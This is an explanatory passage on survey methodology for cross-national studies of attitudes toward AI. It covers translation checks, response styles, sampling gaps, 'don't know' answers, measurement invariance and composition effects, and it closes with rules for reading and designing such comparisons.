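Researchers usually check a translation by having someone translate it back into the original language. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025) did this in *GAAIS-J* for a Japanese version of the General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale, after two people had independently translated the scale. The researchers then gave the Japanese version to 3,689 people in Japan in March 2025.

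The statement "Organizations use AI unethically" still did not work, with a *loading* of only 0.17 on negative attitudes to AI. A loading shows how closely the answers to one question follow the attitude that the whole set measures, and 0.17 means that the two share only about 3 per cent of their variance. The translation may have been accurate. Yamaguchi and colleagues dropped the statement because they suspect that Japanese participants were expressing how much they trusted organisations, which has little to do with AI.

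Language can affect answers even within one country. *Life satisfaction around the world* studied a short life-satisfaction questionnaire in 65 nations. In six of them, people answered in different languages. The study did not find the language versions fully comparable in any of the six, though they came close in India, Canada and China. Part of the problem may be that people who answer in English differ from those who answer in Hindi.

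Some AI researchers have taken more care with translation than others. For their eight-country survey in July 2019, reported in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) hired linguists to find terms that would be hard to translate, then set fixed wording for key terms and answer scales in each language. Flanders and Nungsari had to rely on the World Values Survey's national translations, and they acknowledge that they could not test whether these were equivalent.

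### Agreeing, pleasing and choosing high numbers

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and some prefer the ends of a scale to the middle. If either habit is more common in one country, its average rating can differ from another's even when opinions are the same. For example, if people in two countries are equally afraid of AI and equally hopeful about it, but those in one country typically add 10 points to any rating out of 100, that country will look both more afraid and more hopeful.

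A habit of giving high numbers could therefore help explain Indian respondents' fear, but not their enthusiasm, because the question about society offered two opposite answers rather than a scale. A tendency to give answers they think are socially desirable could help explain the enthusiasm. Kelley and colleagues warn that this tendency is especially likely among members of Indian survey panels, and advise readers to bear it in mind when Indian respondents seem optimistic.

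The same problem may affect questions about government. In spring 2025, 89 per cent of Indian adults told Pew Research Center that they trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, although only 14 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI. They may trust their government, but the interviews were face to face, and some people may hesitate to criticise their country to a stranger.

Such habits may have affected the data from Dong and colleagues. Among participants who gave similar ratings to the traits a job needs and saw AI as matching equally many of them, those who rated AI's potential higher were more afraid of it. People may fear a more capable machine more, but the same pattern would also appear if some participants gave high numbers to everything.

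Comparing each person's answers with one another removes much of this problem. If someone adds 10 points to every rating, the order of the ratings stays the same. The finding that AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries is therefore more reliable than the finding that Indians were more afraid than Turks. However, these comparisons can't show which country is more afraid overall.

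### Comparing oneself with compatriots

People often answer questions about themselves by comparing themselves with those around them. For example, a student in Seoul and a student in a small Kenyan town might both use a chatbot twice a week. If everyone in the first student's class uses one daily, she may call herself a light user, while the second, whose classmates rarely use one, may call himself a heavy user. Asking "How much do you use AI?" could therefore make their use look different, while asking how many times they had used a chatbot in the past week would show that it was the same.

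When people rate themselves against their compatriots, their answers hide differences between countries more than differences within them. In an individualist country, for example, the average individualism rating will drift towards the middle of the scale, even though the ratings still separate more individualist people from less individualist ones. A weak correlation between national averages might then be due to the questions rather than a lack of cultural influence.

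People may also misjudge how afraid of AI their compatriots are. Dong and colleagues asked participants how afraid most people in their country were. Most overestimated this fear, and offering half the participants in South Korea and the UK a reward for accuracy made no clear difference. Someone with average fear may therefore think she is calmer than most and rate her own fear lower.

### People whom surveys miss

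Online panels consist of people with internet access who have agreed to take surveys. Kelley and colleagues note that these panels represent rich countries fairly well but over-represent city-dwellers in poorer ones. Their Indian sample was 70 per cent male, with an average age of 30, and respondents could answer only in English or Hindi. Dong and colleagues also used an online panel, matched to each country's population by age and sex but not by income or where people lived.

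Weighting can only partly correct for the shortage of rural participants in online panels. Researchers can give rural participants more weight to match the rural share of the population, but a villager who belongs to an online panel may have little in common with neighbours who have never been online.

Rich countries have a different problem, which is low response rates. In the World Risk Poll, the typical response rate was 6 per cent in North America and 80 per cent in Middle and Western Africa. If the few North Americans who agree to an interview are unusually trusting or interested in public affairs, an offline sample won't represent the continent well either.

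Attention checks can also make samples less alike. Yamaguchi and colleagues excluded about a third of their 5,575 responses for failed checks. If the share excluded is higher in one country than in another, researchers are comparing a more selected group with a less selected one.

### People who have no opinion

Leaving out people without an opinion can reverse a comparison. In the World Risk Poll, 44 per cent of professionals worldwide and 38 per cent of farmers and other agricultural workers thought AI would mostly help. But 17 per cent of the farmers didn't know, compared with 3 per cent of the professionals. Among people who chose "help" or "harm", 58 per cent of farmers and 53 per cent of professionals chose "help". So professionals are more favourable by one count and farmers by the other. (Neither figure isolates the effect of occupation, because farmers are more common in poorer countries,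 which often differ in their views of AI.)

The World Values Survey has a separate code for people who have not heard of AI, but it doesn't seem to have been used the same way in every country. Flanders and Nungsari report that no one in the Moroccan or Singaporean samples received it. This is hard to believe for Morocco, since many people in comparable countries had not heard of AI. Some Moroccans who had not heard of it may have been recorded as "don't know".

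Estimates depend heavily on how researchers treat "don't know" answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 people give an opinion on AI, 10 have not heard of it and 30 say "don't know". If researchers exclude the "don't know" group, 86 per cent of the remaining people can judge AI. If they count that group as unable to judge, the figure is 60 per cent. In the actual data, this choice changed one country's estimate by 32.4 points. The estimate was of how many people could judge AI, not how many approved of it, but anyone asking whether the public is ready to debate AI would draw opposite conclusions from the two versions.

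### Three levels of measurement invariance

When a survey has several questions about the same attitude, researchers can test whether the questions work the same way in each group. They treat each answer as a starting level, plus the person's attitude multiplied by the question's loading (how strongly the answer depends on that attitude), plus random error.

Suppose a question has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, with a starting level of 1.0 in the first and 1.5 in the second. A person whose attitude is 3 will typically answer 3.4 in the first country (1.0 + 0.8 × 3) and 3.9 in the second. The half-point gap comes entirely from the different starting levels. Within either country, though, someone whose attitude is one point higher will typically answer 0.8 points higher, so the question still shows who is more favourable.

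Researchers distinguish three levels of *measurement invariance*, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong together | The broad structure of the attitude |
| Metric | The loadings | Links, such as how strongly age predicts the attitude |
| Scalar | The starting levels | Average scores |

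*Cross-Cultural Analysis of Volition*, a psychological study of people in Germany, New Zealand and Bangladesh, needed only metric invariance because its aim was to compare relationships between variables. Ranking countries by average attitude requires scalar invariance. If only a few questions fail the invariance test, researchers can let those differ between groups and rely on the others, an approach called partial invariance.

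These tests can't show whether the best-known international results on AI are comparable across countries. Rice and Wu relied on a single question about AI with two main answers, and so did Flanders and Nungsari. The tests require more than one question, and *Assessing Online Flow Across Cultures* adds that researchers can't meaningfully test scalar invariance when a question has only two possible answers.

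### How AI attitude scales perform

To test a level of comparability, researchers hold the loadings or starting levels equal across groups and check how much worse the model fits the answers. Under a common rule, the answers fail the test if a fit index that runs from 0 to 1 falls by more than 0.01.

Jungherr and colleagues tested their scale of support for military AI in nine countries. When they treated support as a single attitude, the model's fit index fell by 0.002 after they set the loadings (how strongly each item reflects support) equal across countries, and by a further 0.015 after they did the same for the intercepts (each item's starting level). The scale therefore reached metric but not scalar invariance, so their finding that hawkish people were more supportive is better supported than any ranking of the nine countries by average support.

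Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025), in *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, tested whether a four-question scale of attitudes to AI works the same way in Poland, the US and the UK. They found no scalar invariance, which means average scores cannot be reliably compared across the three countries. They also found only partial metric invariance, so links between this attitude and people's values may be hard to compare too, even though these countries are more alike than most countries in international surveys.

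The same thing can happen when people judge different uses of AI. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) reports a test across three areas of application. The loadings were similar enough across the areas, but the starting levels were similar enough only after the researchers allowed two of them to differ.

Scalar invariance is a strict standard, but a five-question measure of people's confidence in learning to use AI met it in 12 countries on six continents. When a scale fails the test, a gap between countries may still be real, but part of it may come from the questions. That is a serious problem for a difference of 0.1 points on a five-point scale and a smaller one for a difference of 1 point.

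Comparisons within a country seem safer. In a German sample of 1,083 people, Gnambs et al. (2025) found that their scale of attitudes to AI in work, healthcare and education worked the same way across sex, age, education and employment status. The four-question scale that failed between countries reached scalar invariance between male and female nurses in Peru, according to *Adaptation and Psychometric Properties of an Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (AIAS-4)*. But it did not reach scalar invariance between men and women in a sample of 407 Spanish students, so researchers can't assume that a gap between the sexes is real without testing for invariance first. None of these tests compared supporters of different political parties, who may also interpret a question about AI differently.

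### Worldview scales in Arkansas and Seoul

If a survey measures values badly in one country, those values will seem to matter less there. In *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) gave the same worldview statements to 558 people in Arkansas in December 2015 and January 2016, and to 1,374 people in Seoul in July and August 2019. Three statements measured each of cultural theory's four worldviews. The surveys were about the environment and energy, not AI.

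The researchers calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people answer a set of statements consistently and close to 0 when the answers are unrelated.

| Worldview | Arkansas | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarianism | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Individualism | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Fatalism | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Hierarchism | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The three hierarchy statements were about punishing rule-breakers swiftly, getting ahead by doing as one is told, and society suffering because people disobey authority. People in Arkansas who agreed with one tended to agree with the others, but this pattern did not hold in Seoul. There, agreement with the statement about doing as one is told was linked mainly to individualism, perhaps because people saw it as advice on how to compete.

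Low internal consistency weakens a scale's observed correlations with other opinions. If hierarchism had a true correlation of 0.5 with a view of AI in both places, and alpha is taken as the scale's reliability, researchers would observe correlations of about 0.41 in Arkansas and 0.30 in Seoul. They might conclude that hierarchism matters less to Koreans' views of AI, when in fact the scale measures hierarchism less reliably in Seoul.

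The same worldview can even seem to have opposite effects in different places. More individualist people were less concerned about the environment in Arkansas but more concerned in Seoul. This could be a real cultural difference, as the theory of multiple modernities predicts. But the individualism score in Seoul also partly reflected agreement with doing as one is told, so it measured something different from the Arkansas score. Researchers could not have detected this from alpha, which was almost the same in both places. Those who find that a value is associated with support for AI in one country and opposition in another should first rule out the possibility that their scale measures different things in the two countries.

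Questions about science have similar problems. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) tested an international scale of trust in scientists and found, for example, that a question about whether scientists are qualified worked differently in Italy and Taiwan.

### A gap between groups with different mixes of people

Even when answers are comparable, part of a gap between groups may be a composition effect, meaning that it comes from differences in the groups' makeup. The size of that part can depend on which group is used as the baseline, as the invented figures below show.

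| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are optimistic about science | 60% | 40% |
| Optimists who favour AI | 75% | 60% |
| Others who favour AI | 45% | 55% |
| Everyone who favours AI | 63% | 57% |

Group A is 6 points more favourable. Researchers find the composition effect by changing the mix of people while keeping the rates of support the same. If only 40 per cent of A were optimists, but support stayed at 75 per cent among optimists and 45 per cent among everyone else, A's overall support would be 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 45 = 57 per cent. By this calculation, composition accounts for all 6 points.

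They could equally well start with B. If B had 60 per cent optimists and kept its own rates, its support would rise from 57 to 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 55 = 58 per cent, so composition would account for only 1 point.

Both calculations are correct. In A, optimists are 30 points more favourable than others, but in B they are only 5 points more favourable. The same 20-point difference in the share of optimists therefore produces a 6-point difference in favourability using A's figures and a 1-point difference using B's.

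In the World Values Survey, science optimism clearly predicted favourable views of AI in secular countries but not in religious-traditional ones. How much of the gap between those groups is attributed to optimism therefore depends on which group's relationship between optimism and views of AI is used. Rice and Wu had the same problem when they adjusted for people's characteristics across all 20 economies. Their combined model gave each characteristic the same weight everywhere, although their separate models suggested that the weights differed.

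Poor measurement could also produce B's figures. Suppose that in both groups support is 75 per cent among true optimists and 45 per cent among others, but many people in B misunderstand the question about science. Of every 100 people in B, the survey records 40 as optimists, but only 20 of them are, and another 20 true optimists are among the remaining 60. Support would be 60 per cent among the recorded optimists (15 + 9 out of 40) and 55 per cent among the others (15 + 18 out of 60), which are the rates in the table. Optimism would then matter as much in B as in A, and composition would explain the whole gap.

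### Rules for reading and designing comparisons

A reader who meets a ranking of countries can check several things before believing it:

- Read the question and its answer options before the numbers. A ranking by fear of AI judges is not a ranking by attitude to AI.
- Put the people without an opinion back in, first as if all of them had said "bad" and then as if all had said "good". In the survey Rice and Wu used, this gives a range of 67 to 88 per cent for India, roughly 72 to 85 for Singapore and 37 to 53 for France. India could rank above or below Singapore, but it is clearly above France on that question.
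- Look for a test of scalar invariance if the claim is about averages, and of metric invariance if it is about what predicts attitudes. Where there is only one question, trust large gaps that also appear with a different wording, and ignore small ones.
- Treat an online sample from a poorer country as a sample of its internet users. If possible, compare them with internet users elsewhere.
- When an article attributes a gap to age, education or values, ask whose rates the authors used, and whether the other group's rates would give a similar answer.

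Researchers can prevent some of these problems when they design a new survey. They can ask how often people did something last month instead of whether they do it "a lot", and include as many unfavourable statements as favourable ones, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out. To check a translation, they can randomly assign bilingual people to one of the two versions. Because people don't choose their version, any systematic difference in their answers comes from the language.

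Researchers can also ask everyone to rate the same fictional person, such as a nurse who lets AI write her notes but checks every line. If Indians call her "very trusting" of AI and Germans call her "slightly trusting", the two groups are using the scale differently, and researchers can adjust people's ratings of themselves to match. This works only if people in both countries understand the description in the same way, so it must be translated as carefully as the rest of the survey.
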